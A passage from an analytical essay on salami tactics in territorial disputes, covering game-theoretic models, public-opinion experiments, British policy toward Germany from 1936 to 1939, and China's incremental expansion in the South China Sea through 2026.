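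In Treisman's model, a central power faces two challengers in turn, and neither knows whether the power is strong or weak. Suppose the stake in each contest is 2, fighting reduces each participant's payoff by 1, and the challengers think the power is 75 percent likely to be strong. A strong power that fights takes the full stake from the first challenger, but is then too exhausted to take more than 1.25 from the second.

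If the power has not fought the first challenger, the second challenger has a 75 percent chance of meeting a fresh, strong opponent and losing 3, an expected loss of 2.25. It would lose only 2 by giving in, so it gives in. If the power has just fought, the second challenger has the same chance of losing 2.25, an expected loss of about 1.7, so it attacks. A strong power ends up with 2 if it lets the first challenge pass and 1.25 if it fights both, so it lets the first one pass. A weak power does the same, so neither damages its reputation by doing so.

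The argument holds only if the power's reputation is good enough that the second challenger expects to meet a strong opponent. It fails if fighting uses up few resources, because the power can then fight everybody. Treisman was also thinking mainly of separate challengers, not of one that keeps returning. A footnote extends the argument to a challenger with unlimited long-run aims, as long as it asks for only a limited amount each time. Yielding then only postpones the fight, but a state with other enemies may survive longer that way.

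### Small attacks as tests

In these models a challenger takes a slice because it wants the slice, but it may also want to find out what the defender will do. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) studies a small "probative" attack that a larger one may follow. The defender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, and loses something if it goes back on its word. Strong defenders lose less by punishing than weak ones do. Some challengers will make the first attack whatever the defender has announced, and some of those will then stop of their own accord. The rest are opportunists.

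Some challengers stop on their own, so a defender that waits can avoid punishing them needlessly. In one outcome of the model, both strong and weak defenders ignore the small attack, and opportunists don't attack at all because they expect heavy punishment for the large attack. In another outcome, a strong defender punishes the small attack to show its strength, while a weak defender does nothing and the opportunist goes on to the large attack. Ignoring the small attack therefore reveals weakness only if a strong defender would have punished it.

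Levine and Ohanian describe appeasement in the first outcome as a sign of strength. That goes a little too far, because both types of defender appease, so a challenger can learn nothing from it. Opportunists stay away because they expect punishment later. The paper's historical examples are only illustrations. Turkey counts as a challenger with limited aims because it invaded Cyprus in 1974 and attacked no further in the next 49 years, which nobody could have known in 1974. The model's second attack is also larger than its first, which gives a defender that has waited a clear occasion to respond, but a challenger that kept taking small steps would never provide one.

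*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) gives a different reason why a challenger might keep its steps small. In its model, the challenger makes a demand each period, and the defender either accepts it for that period or breaks off relations for good, which between states means war. Only the defender knows how bad a war would be for it. After each acceptance, the challenger raises its estimate of the defender's limit, so one might expect its demands to rise gradually.

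The economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that a challenger should not raise its demand after the defender accepts. The challenger already weighed the gain from asking for slightly more against the risk of refusal when it chose its opening demand. Acceptance does not change that balance, so the challenger's best course is to repeat the same demand forever.

Gieczewski adds small, temporary changes in the defender's willingness to accept demands, such as shifts in public opinion, which the challenger cannot observe. A slightly higher demand then makes the defender break off only if it is already close to its limit and its willingness happens to be low at that moment. If each condition has a 1 percent chance, the risk is about one in ten thousand, and in every other case the challenger gains the whole increase. A very small increase therefore carries almost no risk, and the same is true of the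 next one. The demands rise, sometimes slowly and sometimes in jumps, until the defender breaks off.

The result is clearest when the defender thinks only about the present. A defender that looks ahead may stop the climb by treating any small increase as a warning of much larger ones, though this is harder if it cannot see exactly what the challenger does. If nothing stops the climb, it ends in a fight, whereas Fearon's defender disappears without one. Gieczewski's defender loses no strength along the way, so it can still fight when a demand becomes intolerable.

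### Does the defender have to be ignorant?

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) concludes that it can be rational to accept every step and lose everything. Its attacker faces two possible victims and targets one first, which is close to the original Hungarian sense of salami tactics. Fighting alone is worse for a victim than surrendering, but fighting together is better. If the second victim knew its turn was coming, it would join the first, and the first would then resist. The attacker can take both without a fight only if the second victim thinks the quarrel may not concern it.

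The second victim stands aside when its chance of being next is at most p₂ + d/ℓ, where p₂ is the attacker's chance of beating both victims together, d is the loss from fighting and ℓ is the loss from conquest. Suppose p₂ is 0.3 and d is a fifth of ℓ, so the limit is 50 percent. Suppose also that the value the attacker places on each victim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the attacker's losses from an attack are 0.2, the second victim should put its chance of being next at about 67 percent, so it joins the fight. If those losses are 0.5, the chance falls to about 33 percent, and standing aside becomes reasonable.

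A higher cost of aggression can make it easier to pick off victims one at a time, because an observer can more easily believe that the attacker had some special reason for this particular attack. Che and colleagues claim only that costly attacks look more like exceptions when they happen, not that they are more common.

Fearon's defender, by contrast, knows what is coming and still gives way. These results differ mostly because the slices differ in size. Che and colleagues' attacker takes a whole victim at a time, while Fearon's challenger takes 2 percent of the territory. If Fearon's challenger had to take the defender's half in ten equal pieces, each would be 5 percent of the territory, and the defender would fight over the first one. The defender in Maass's example would do the same if it knew that all ten slices were coming. A defender that knows what is coming can therefore protect itself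 against large slices, but it will still give up slices so small that delaying the war is worth more than the land.

In Treisman's model, too, the defender may yield to a challenger even when it knows that challenger's aims perfectly well. The challengers, however, must be unsure how strong the defender is.

The models therefore differ on how a defender should respond when a challenger's ultimate goal becomes public. In Powell's model and Che and colleagues' model, a defender that believes the news should resist, and in Maass's model it should too if enough is left to fight for. In Fearon's model the news should make no difference, because the defender knew the goal from the start.

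## Why do defenders hold back even when the pattern is visible?

Real governments have let steps pass even while their ministers were discussing where those steps might lead. What a defender stands to lose by responding, which the models already include, explains some of this restraint. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for other causes in how people perceive gradual change, public opinion, the difficulty of proving who did what, and the conflicting interests of allies.

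### Gradual change

Someone who judges each step against the one before it may not notice how far things have moved from the start. Gino and Bazerman tested this idea in four laboratory experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009).

In the first, 76 people, mostly students, looked at 16 photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They could reject the estimate, or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by roughly 40 cents a round, passed the 10 percent limit in the fourth round and reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24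 percent in the group that had seen the sudden jump.

Some participants may have noticed that the estimates were exaggerated and approved them anyway. They earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, and a computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was badly wrong. Approving a badly wrong estimate of $14 therefore earned them about 6 cents on average. In a later experiment with 148 people, Gino and Bazerman paid half of the participants a fixed fee, and the gap narrowed to 31 percent with gradual change against 16 percent with abrupt change. When they paid 65 other people $1 for each correct verdict, the figures were 19 percent with gradual change and 3 percent with abrupt change.

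In the remaining experiment, 74 people made their own estimates after twelve rounds of judging other people's. Those who had seen the gradual climb guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The climb seemed to have shifted their judgment, though not nearly as far as $14.

Bazerman, one of the two authors, no longer stands by the paper's claims. In a February 2025 statement on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Many Co-Authors' web page about the origin of the paper's data, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Critics had accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's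 history to lose tenure, as GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reported.

The experiments therefore cannot support the claim that people overlook gradual wrongdoing by others. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a separate experiment in which people cheated about twice as much when the opportunities grew gradually. But that experiment measured people's own cheating, so it may better explain how a challenger gets drawn in than why a defender looks away.

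Other research suggests that observers often expect small wrongs to lead to larger ones. In four studies reported in *On the Highway to Hell*, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro found that people judged someone who had committed an immoral act as more likely to behave immorally in the future than to have done so in the past. Across eight samples from three nations, *Religiosity and Slippery Slope Thinking* found that this kind of expectation helps explain why more religious people favour harsher punishment, especially for minor transgressions. People who think this way would object quickly to a first slice.

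### How the public reacts to a loss

An attack can also make people more willing to fight. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) gave an online sample of Americans a scenario in which American and Chinese military aircraft confronted each other over the East China Sea. Of those who read about a fatal Chinese attack, 64 percent were willing to use force to back up American claims, compared with 40 percent of those who read about no attack.

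The attack might have hardened opinion simply by showing that China was hostile. To test this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a version in which the aircraft flew dangerously close together and either just missed or collided, killing the American pilot. Respondents drew much the same conclusions about China's intentions in both cases, but those who read about the collision wanted a stronger response. When the pilot instead died in a storm on a routine patrol, respondents became no more willing to fight, which fits an explanation based on honour and reputation better than one based on the loss alone.

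The effect may be smaller for troops stationed abroad as a tripwire, a small force placed where an attack on it is expected to bring in a larger one. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) found in two experiments that hypothetical attacks on such troops raised Americans' support for escalation only modestly, and that a desire for revenge explained the increase better than concern for reputation did.

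All these scenarios involved attacks or deaths, whereas a challenger that occupies an empty reef gives the public nobody to avenge. The experiments did not directly test a bloodless seizure, but they suggest why a challenger would try hard to avoid killing anyone. They also suggest that a campaign of small steps can collapse by accident if a collision or a nervous sentry causes a death.

Territory can arouse strong feelings even without bloodshed. *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution* (2022) reports a survey experiment in Japan in which people were more likely to see a disputed territory as indivisible if their country had owned it historically. Those who believed this most strongly were much less willing to negotiate and more supportive of confrontational policies, including military action.

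The closest test of a small seizure also comes from Japan. *To war or not to war* (Nguyen Cao 2025) reports a December 2021 survey that asked 1,905 voters to imagine that China had occupied a feature in the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. In the scenario, the Japanese government first took a tough line and then backed down. The reason it gave for backing down varied between groups of respondents, who rated its conduct from −2 (strongly disapprove) to 2 (strongly approve).

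When the government gave no reason, its average rating was −0.52. When it cited the risk of war, its rating rose to −0.17, and the share of respondents who approved was 15 percentage points higher. When it cited the casualties that would result from retaking the feature, the rating was −0.07 and approval was 17 points higher. Promising to take China to an international court or to seek United Nations mediation had an even larger positive effect. Warning of Chinese economic sanctions made no significant difference, which suggests that people did not consider trade a good reason to lose territory.

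A leader who wants to leave a slice unanswered can therefore reduce the political damage, though backing down remained unpopular. Some of the damage probably came from the government breaking its word, since it had talked tough in every version of the story. A government that said little at the start might suffer less damage, which gives cautious leaders a reason to keep their first statements vague. The survey doesn't show whether voters would have preferred a fight, because Nguyen Cao did not include a version in which Japan sent troops.

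Voters may weigh much the same things as governments do. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that they balance the downsides of a harsh response against the risk that giving way will damage their country's reputation or encourage others. When both are large, their preferences become more moderate. A leader who wants public support for resisting early may then find no clear majority for any response.

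### Doubts about who is responsible

A government has to establish what happened and who was behind it before it responds. The excuses Schelling described for probes can slow this down, and even a few days may be enough for the challenger to complete the change. China's maritime militia, whose boats can pass for fishing vessels, and the Russian soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014 without insignia both created such doubts.

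The defender may be fairly sure who is responsible and still have to persuade others. In *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts*, Becker argues that challengers now keep their steps small partly to avoid penalties from third countries and international bodies. The first steps are so minor that outsiders cannot easily assign blame. Observers who missed the original provocation may mistake the defender for the aggressor if it hits back, but if it does nothing, the challenger can say there is no dispute.

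Becker thinks the defender's choices are still poor even when the violations have become too numerous to be accidents. Sending an aircraft across the border in answer to each intrusion looks petty, and a full-scale response to all of them looks out of proportion to the latest one. Meanwhile, the news media, which prefer novelty, have lost interest in a conflict that seems permanent.

Becker supports this argument with cases chosen to illustrate it, mainly Russia's intervention in Ukraine and North Korea's disputes with the West. He does not measure how long deniability delays a response or compare deniable seizures with open ones, so it is hard to know how much deniability contributes. Governments have also given way to challengers who acted openly and immediately admitted it, so doubts about responsibility can be only part of the explanation.

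### Allies with different stakes

Each slice a challenger takes may harm several states, but rarely equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three allies lose 5, 3 and 1 from a seizure, and that reversing it would certainly succeed but mean a loss of 6 for an ally acting alone. The seizure takes 9 from the allies together, so they should reverse it, but none of them loses as much as 6, so none will act alone. They could share the burden, but each has a reason to understate its own interest so that the others contribute more, and the challenger can complete the next step while they argue.

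A formal alliance reduces this problem but does not remove it. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be military. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally* summarises a survey experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, India and Brazil. An alliance with the victim of an invasion increased public support for sending troops, but the effect was weaker in the countries outside NATO.

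The same difference shows up in American opinion. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* reports a July 2025 survey in which majorities of both parties opposed sending troops to help Ukraine, while defending European NATO members against a Russian invasion remained the top priority. These questions concerned invasions, and presumably fewer people would want to send troops over an uninhabited island, even an ally's.

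Allies who expect help may still not want to escalate. Nguyen Cao and colleagues found that signals of American support made the public more likely to believe that the United States would intervene in a territorial dispute, but did not increase support for escalation. If this is typical, reassurance from a powerful ally does little to overcome public reluctance to escalate.

### Britain and Germany, 1936 to 1939

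British ministers in the 1930s faced several of these problems at once. They recognised the threat from Germany, which a committee of senior officials had named as Britain's "ultimate potential enemy" as early as 1934, but they disagreed about how much Hitler wanted and what Britain could do to stop him. The Cabinet's discussions were often about the kind of doubt over a rival's aims that Powell modelled.

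The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region bordering France, Belgium and Luxembourg. Germany had freely accepted the ban in the Locarno treaty of 1925, which Britain helped to guarantee. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in about 20,000 soldiers without making a prior demand, which made the move a fait accompli. That day he also offered new non-aggression pacts and a German return to the League of Nations.

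Few British ministers thought the demilitarised zone was worth a war. In February Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, had suggested that Britain and France give it up in negotiations while it still had bargaining value. On 11 March the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the Cabinet that France might smash Germany with Russian help, but that this would probably only turn Germany Bolshevik. Much of the navy was in the Mediterranean because of a dispute with Italy over its invasion of Abyssinia.

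The French had more at stake but were no readier to act. Their generals said that even a limited operation would need a large mobilisation, and an election was only weeks away. French ministers asked Britain to support sanctions, but British ministers urged restraint, so each government could point to the other's reluctance.

**Austria.** Two years later Hitler combined a threat with a fait accompli. On 11 March 1938 he forced the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, to resign by threatening to invade, and German troops marched in the next morning anyway. Hermann Göring had dictated a telegram in which Schuschnigg's Nazi successor supposedly asked for German troops to restore order. When Schuschnigg sought British advice, Lord Halifax, who had replaced Eden, replied that Britain could not recommend a course that might expose Austria to dangers Britain could not protect it from. France was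 between governments. Cheering crowds also made it harder to present the invasion as a conquest.

Neville Chamberlain, by then prime minister, wrote to his sister the next day that force was evidently the only argument Germany understood. In the same letter he hoped that Europe might settle down if Czechoslovakia could escape a similar coup. Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, told the House of Commons that Europe faced "a programme of aggression, nicely calculated and timed, unfolding stage by stage".

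Ministers considered this possibility and mostly rejected it. On 18 March Halifax told the Cabinet's foreign policy committee that he saw Germany as trying to unite the German people and did not believe it had a lust for conquest on a Napoleonic scale. The chiefs of staff advised that Britain and its possible allies could not prevent Germany from overrunning western Czechoslovakia. They also had to think about Italy and Japan, which gives some support to Treisman's point about saving forces for other rivals.

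**The Sudetenland.** About three million German speakers lived in Czechoslovakia, mostly in the border areas called the Sudetenland. France had promised to defend the country but did not want to fight without Britain, which had promised nothing. The Soviet Union had promised to help only if France did. On 24 March Chamberlain refused a guarantee but warned that a war might well spread beyond the countries with legal obligations. In a poll that month by the British Institute of Public Opinion, 33 percent favoured promising to help Czechoslovakia if Germany treated it as it had treated Austria, and 43 percent were against.

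In September Hitler demanded the Sudetenland under threat of war. Chamberlain flew to meet him at Berchtesgaden, and Britain and France then pressed the Czechoslovak government into agreeing. When Chamberlain returned to Germany with its agreement a week later, Hitler said it was no longer enough and demanded an almost immediate German occupation.

On 24 September Chamberlain told the Cabinet that the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth when he said he wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe. Chamberlain believed he was. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, wanted immediate mobilisation. Halifax was at first inclined to accept the new terms, but after a sleepless night he told his colleagues that Hitler had given nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war. At Munich, on the night of 29 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to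 a German occupation in stages over ten days, and Duff Cooper resigned.

Germany gained the Sudetenland through a coerced cession, which falls outside the definition of salami tactics used here. Czechoslovakia still held the territory and had mobilised its army, much of it behind strong fortifications. Germany would have had to start the war, so in Schelling's terms Hitler still had the last clear chance to avoid a collision. The defender's usual problem after a fait accompli therefore cannot explain Munich. Fear of war and doubt about Hitler's aims explain more. The Cabinet also seems to have kept the earlier steps in view, since its members were arguing about where the series would end.

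On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. President Emil Hácha had signed his consent in Berlin a few hours earlier, after Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Britain had agreed at Munich to join a guarantee of what remained of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain told the Commons that the guarantee no longer applied, because Slovakia's declaration of independence the day before had broken up the state from within. Germany had pushed the Slovaks into declaring independence.

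Two days later, in Birmingham, Chamberlain took a different tone and asked whether this was the last attack on a small state or a step toward dominating the world by force. On 31 March he promised British support if anyone threatened Poland's independence. Hitler could not describe the occupation of Prague as uniting Germans, so the British learned something about his aims that the earlier steps had not shown. But by then Germany had the Czech army's weapons and the large Škoda arms works, although Britain had also used the time to strengthen its air defences.

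### How clear was the pattern at the time?

People who know how the 1930s ended tend to overestimate how obvious the ending was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this tendency in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely from the start than other readers did, and most did not realise that knowing it had influenced them.

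This probably distorts our view of the Rhineland case most. In 1936 a German government that wanted only to escape the restrictions of Versailles would have remilitarised the Rhineland, just as one that wanted to conquer Europe would. Turkey refortified the Black Sea straits that year, which a peace treaty had also demilitarised, and did not go on to conquer its neighbours. Unlike Germany, Turkey had asked the other powers first, but its case shows that wanting to end a treaty restriction was not in itself a sign of unlimited ambition.

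Historians who examined the German orders found that the troops were to make a fighting retreat if the French advanced, so the French could not have counted on a bloodless success. Many later accounts assume instead that the Germans would have gone straight home, and Hitler reportedly said afterwards that he would have had to withdraw in disgrace. Hitler also improvised at times. He decided to invade Austria within days of Schuschnigg unexpectedly announcing a referendum on independence.

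By September 1938, the pattern was easier to see without hindsight. Hitler had taken Austria after promising to respect its independence, and had raised his demands as soon as Chamberlain met them. Halifax and Duff Cooper recognized the pattern from the same evidence that Chamberlain had. In October, after Hitler had said that he had no more territorial ambitions in Europe, the British Institute of Public Opinion asked people whether they believed him. Fewer than one in ten did, yet about half were satisfied with Chamberlain as prime minister. Many of them evidently expected Hitler to take more but were still relieved that Britain had not gone to war over the Sudetenland.

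## How did China build and hold islands in the South China Sea?

China has been extending its control of the South China Sea for more than fifty years, whereas Hitler took three to get from the Rhineland to Prague. It last fought a battle there in 1988. Since then it has occupied Mischief Reef, taken over Scarborough Shoal and turned seven reefs into artificial islands, three of them with long runways. Parts of this expansion closely fit the definition of salami tactics, and commentators often treat the whole as the leading modern example. The island-building, the best-known part, fits less well than people usually assume.

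### The claims and the first reefs

In *Dynamics of Assertiveness in the South China Sea*, the political scientist Andrew Chubb counts seven governments in the disputes: China, the Philippines, Vietnam, Taiwan, Malaysia, Brunei and Indonesia. Some of the disputes are over land. China, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim all of the Paracel Islands in the north and all of the Spratly Islands in the south, and the Philippines and Malaysia claim some of the Spratlys. China, Taiwan and the Philippines also claim Scarborough Shoal, a ring of coral about 120 nautical miles west of Luzon, the main Philippine island.

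Other disputes concern the water. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state an exclusive economic zone, usually reaching 200 nautical miles from shore, in which it controls fishing and the seabed. China claims rights inside a "nine-dash line" on its maps, which encloses most of the sea and extends far into its neighbours' zones. Under the convention, a rock that stays above water at high tide has a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, but a reef that is underwater at high tide normally has none of its own, even if a state piles sand on it.

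China drove South Vietnam out of the western Paracels in 1974, but it held nothing in the Spratlys until 1988, when it occupied six reefs and killed 64 Vietnamese sailors in a clash over one of them. By then its rivals held nearly all the Spratly features with natural dry land.

In late 1994, China took Mischief Reef, which lies within the Philippine exclusive economic zone, by putting up what it described as a base for fishermen. Chubb recounts in *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* that when the Philippines discovered the buildings, the Chinese embassy in Manila blamed "low-level functionaries" who had acted without the government's knowledge. Schelling expected this kind of excuse from a state making a probe. The excuse was untrue if Liu Guojun, a Chinese fisheries official, remembered correctly. He recalled receiving a top-secret directive in August 1994 and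 hearing from two vice-ministers that "the higher levels" had made the decision.

No Filipinos had been living on Mischief Reef, so China did not have to expel anyone. American forces had left their Philippine bases two years earlier, and the Philippine navy was too weak to evict the Chinese. Manila removed Chinese markers from other reefs and arrested some fishermen, while the United States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) publicly expressed concern. China became more cautious elsewhere but kept the reef.

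### Scarborough Shoal, 2012

On 10 April 2012 the Philippine navy's largest ship, a former American coast guard cutter from the 1960s, found eight Chinese fishing boats in the lagoon at Scarborough Shoal with a catch of giant clams and live sharks. Before the sailors could arrest the crews, two unarmed Chinese surveillance ships moved between the navy ship and the fishing boats. Chubb points out that the surveillance ships were close enough to help only because they were on a regular patrol, a practice China had begun in the South China Sea five years earlier.

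Manila soon replaced its warship with a coast guard vessel to avoid seeming to militarise the dispute. China sent more ships, held up Philippine bananas at its ports and discouraged tourists from visiting the Philippines. In June American diplomats thought they had arranged for both sides to withdraw. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships either stayed or soon came back, and Beijing denied having agreed to anything. China has controlled access to the shoal ever since.

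For two months neither side controlled the shoal, and either could have prevented a collision by leaving. Once the Philippine ships had left, they could return only by pushing through a line of civilian vessels with the Chinese navy behind them. The United States could have escorted the Philippine ships, but it took no position on who owned the shoal, and nobody had fired a shot. Its diplomats protested and kept negotiating. The Philippines could pursue arbitration without sending ships, and it began a case against China in January 2013.

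### Wrapping the cabbage

In 2013, Zhang Zhaozhong, a Chinese rear admiral and television commentator, called the method a "cabbage" strategy because layers of boats wrap around a disputed feature like leaves. Fishing boats go nearest to it, law-enforcement ships surround them, and warships wait farther out.

Many of the fishing boats belong to the maritime militia, whose crews take orders from the Chinese armed forces and sometimes do little fishing. Their job is to occupy disputed waters. A foreign warship that fires on them looks like an aggressor attacking fishermen, and one that tries to push past them meets the coast guard. China created its present coast guard in 2013 by merging several civilian agencies, and put it under military command in 2018. Its largest ships outweigh most of the warships in the region. They block and ram other vessels and use water cannon, which can smash windows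 and injure people but which few governments would call an armed attack. The navy seldom has to act, because rivals can see it nearby and know they would lose if they answered the coast guard with gunfire.

At each layer, the defender therefore has to choose between accepting the situation and escalating, the same choice that a fait accompli creates. The United States could defeat the outer layer but has no obvious way to use a destroyer against the inner one. The arrangement also has the weakness of crowding ships from different services into a small area. In August 2025, a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal while both were chasing a Philippine vessel.

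### Seven reefs in the Spratlys

Late in 2013, Chinese dredgers began to cut up coral and sand around the Spratly reefs and pump the material onto the reefs. They worked on all seven reefs that China held. The table gives approximate areas from satellite images and the legal status that the arbitral tribunal later found each reef to have had in its natural state.

| Reef | Year China occupied it | Natural status | New land (acres) |
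|---|---|---|---|
| Mischief | 1994 | submerged at high tide | 1,380 |
| Subi | 1988 | submerged at high tide | 980 |
| Fiery Cross | 1988 | rock | 680 |
| Cuarteron | 1988 | rock | 56 |
| Gaven | 1988 | rock | 34 |
| Johnson | 1988 | rock | 27 |
| Hughes | 1988 | submerged at high tide | 19 |

In total, China created almost 3,200 acres of land, or about 13 square kilometres, more than nine-tenths of it on the three largest islands. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had made 2,900 acres by June 2015, and that in 20 months it had created 17 times as much land as all the other claimants together had in 40 years. Work on this scale, done in public and photographed by satellites every few days, is hard to describe as a slice too small to notice.

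Beijing revealed the purpose of the islands more gradually. In April 2015 its foreign ministry said they were for search and rescue, weather observation, fishing and safe navigation, but also mentioned military defence. In June it announced that the dredging would soon end and construction would follow. In September President Xi Jinping said at the White House, alongside President Obama, that China did not intend to pursue militarisation in the Spratlys. By the end of 2016 satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands, which the Chinese defence ministry called legitimate self-defence. China added anti-ship missiles in 2018 and cited American naval patrols as the reason. Chubb also lists extensive radar, climate-controlled hangars for fighter jets and runways that can take bombers.

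American officials generally regard Xi's statement as a broken promise. Chinese officials answer that a state may defend its own territory and that defensive weapons are not militarisation. Missile batteries are military by any ordinary standard, but Xi had stated only an intention and had not defined "militarisation", so Washington could not point to a particular act as the violation. China built the islands first, then added runways, then guns, and then missiles.

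The United States had few good ways to respond while China was dredging. Ashton Carter, the defence secretary, called for a halt in May 2015, and a navy patrol aircraft took a television crew over the reefs. In October the destroyer USS Lassen sailed within 12 nautical miles of Subi Reef. That patrol and later ones challenged China's claims over the surrounding water, but they could not undo the construction and were not meant to. In 2020 Washington restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies for helping to build the islands, roughly five years after most of the work had finished. Sanctions in 2014 might have cost the dredging companies more, but they seem unlikely to have stopped a project so important to the Chinese state.

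To stop the dredging by force, the United States would have had to blockade reefs that Chinese troops had occupied for 20 years or more. Once the dredging was done, it would have had to bomb or besiege inhabited bases. Even that would not have restored the earlier situation, because the coral was dead and the sand would have remained.

ASEAN's 2002 declaration with China on conduct in the South China Sea did not help much either. The parties promised self-restraint and gave one specific example, refraining from settling uninhabited features. The declaration did not mention enlarging inhabited ones, and China could truthfully say that it had occupied no new reefs.

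### The 2016 award

The tribunal ruled on the Philippine lawsuit on 12 July 2016. It found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line beyond what the convention allowed, and that no feature in the Spratlys met the convention's requirements for an exclusive economic zone. It therefore placed Mischief Reef in the Philippine zone and ruled that China had broken the law by building there. It also found that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen from their traditional grounds at Scarborough Shoal. The tribunal did not decide who owned any rock or island, because the convention does not cover sovereignty over land.

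The convention lets states exclude military activities from arbitration, and China had done so. But Chinese officials had repeatedly said that the building served mainly civilian purposes, and the tribunal accepted this, so the exclusion did not prevent a ruling on Mischief Reef. The tribunal declined to rule on the stand-off at Second Thomas Shoal, where military vessels faced one another.

China had refused to take part in the arbitration and called the award null and void. No court or police force could make it leave. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become the Philippine president two weeks before the award, set it aside in the hope of better relations and Chinese investment. That October, Filipino fishermen could work around Scarborough Shoal again, though not inside the lagoon. By being conciliatory, the Philippines recovered a little of what it had lost in 2012, but only for as long as China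 allowed it.

### Second Thomas Shoal

The roles are almost reversed at Second Thomas Shoal, a submerged reef about 20 nautical miles from Mischief. In 1999 the Philippines ran an old landing ship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground there and left a few marines aboard. Manila intended this as its own fait accompli in answer to the Chinese buildings on Mischief Reef. The ship is rusting badly, but it is still a commissioned naval vessel, so an attack on it would be an attack on the Philippine armed forces. The marines serve as a tripwire. China would have to start the shooting, and it has not done so in more than a quarter of a century.

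China has tried to make the Philippine marines leave by controlling their supplies. In March 2014 Chinese ships turned back a supply mission, and the Philippines dropped food from the air. From 2023 China's coast guard often used water cannon, and on 17 June 2024 Chinese crews with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, and a sailor lost a thumb. A senior official in Manila first suggested that this was probably a misunderstanding. Within days the defence secretary contradicted him and called it an illegal use of force, but the government still did not call it an armed attack, which might have activated its defence treaty with the United States. The following month China and the Philippines reached a provisional arrangement on supplies.

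The arrangement has held up unevenly. *Chinese and Philippine maritime forces clash at Second Thomas Shoal* (Dang, 2026) reports that men in a Chinese speedboat and a Philippine dinghy exchanged blows there in July 2026. AsiaOne's *China's coast guard monitors the Philippines resupplying vessel at disputed shoal* (2026) describes a delivery in October that the Chinese coast guard watched and allowed, a month after Manila accused it of obstructing one.

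China's pressure resembles the Berlin blockade more than salami tactics, because no single day of obstruction gains China anything lasting. China will get the shoal only if the Philippines gives up or the ship falls apart. The Philippines has also used small steps, by quietly repairing the hull.

### Scarborough Shoal again, 2025 and 2026

China has never built an island at Scarborough Shoal. In early 2016 American officials thought it was about to. Obama reportedly warned Xi against it in March, and American attack aircraft flew near the shoal in April. China sent no dredgers. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether the warning was the reason, but building a permanent structure there has been an unofficial red line ever since.

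China has recently taken several steps short of that limit. In September 2025 it declared a nature reserve at the shoal, and in October it installed two buoys. In *Occupational Risk?*, Sato (2026) used the position signals that ships broadcast to measure the Chinese coast guard's presence in ship-days, counting one ship on one day as one ship-day. The total rose from 516 in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, and reached 933 in the first six months of 2026. The 2026 figure averages about five ships a day, compared with one or two in 2024. These ships patrolled a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, and six to eight militia vessels covered the water inside it. The arrangement is similar to Zhang's cabbage but covers a far larger area.

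The Philippines increased its own patrols near the shoal by 43 percent from the year before, but only to 43 ship-days a month. Sato found encounters between the two sides on 112 days in the half-year. The count may be too low, since satellite images sometimes showed ships that were not broadcasting.

On 25 May 2026 the Philippines found a floating platform, six metres square, with people on it in the shoal's lagoon. Philippine officials feared it was the start of an island base (Associated Press, *The Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on the disputed South China Sea*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry replied that anything China did at the shoal, including research, was among "the legitimate rights of a sovereign state". Observers quoted by Robles in *‘Not a single inch’* (2026) thought Beijing might be repeating an old method of using scientific work to prepare for a military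 presence. On 16 June Manila promised to block any structure, and the next day the platform was gone.

China removed the platform, but the buoys remained. The platform may have been a probe that China withdrew when it met resistance, or the researchers may simply have completed their work. The Chinese embassy had called it a temporary research facility, and a Chinese survey ship had been finishing an expedition at the shoal when the platform appeared. Both explanations could be true. The platform might have stayed if nobody had objected, and removing it left Beijing with nothing to explain.

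There were more confrontations in the summer. *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes a rare June stand-off between the two navies, which usually leave this work to their coast guards. *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed shoal* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chinese vessels followed American and Philippine ships patrolling together nearby at the end of the month. Clashes broke out at the shoal on two days in late July, and the Chinese coast guard again used water cannon.

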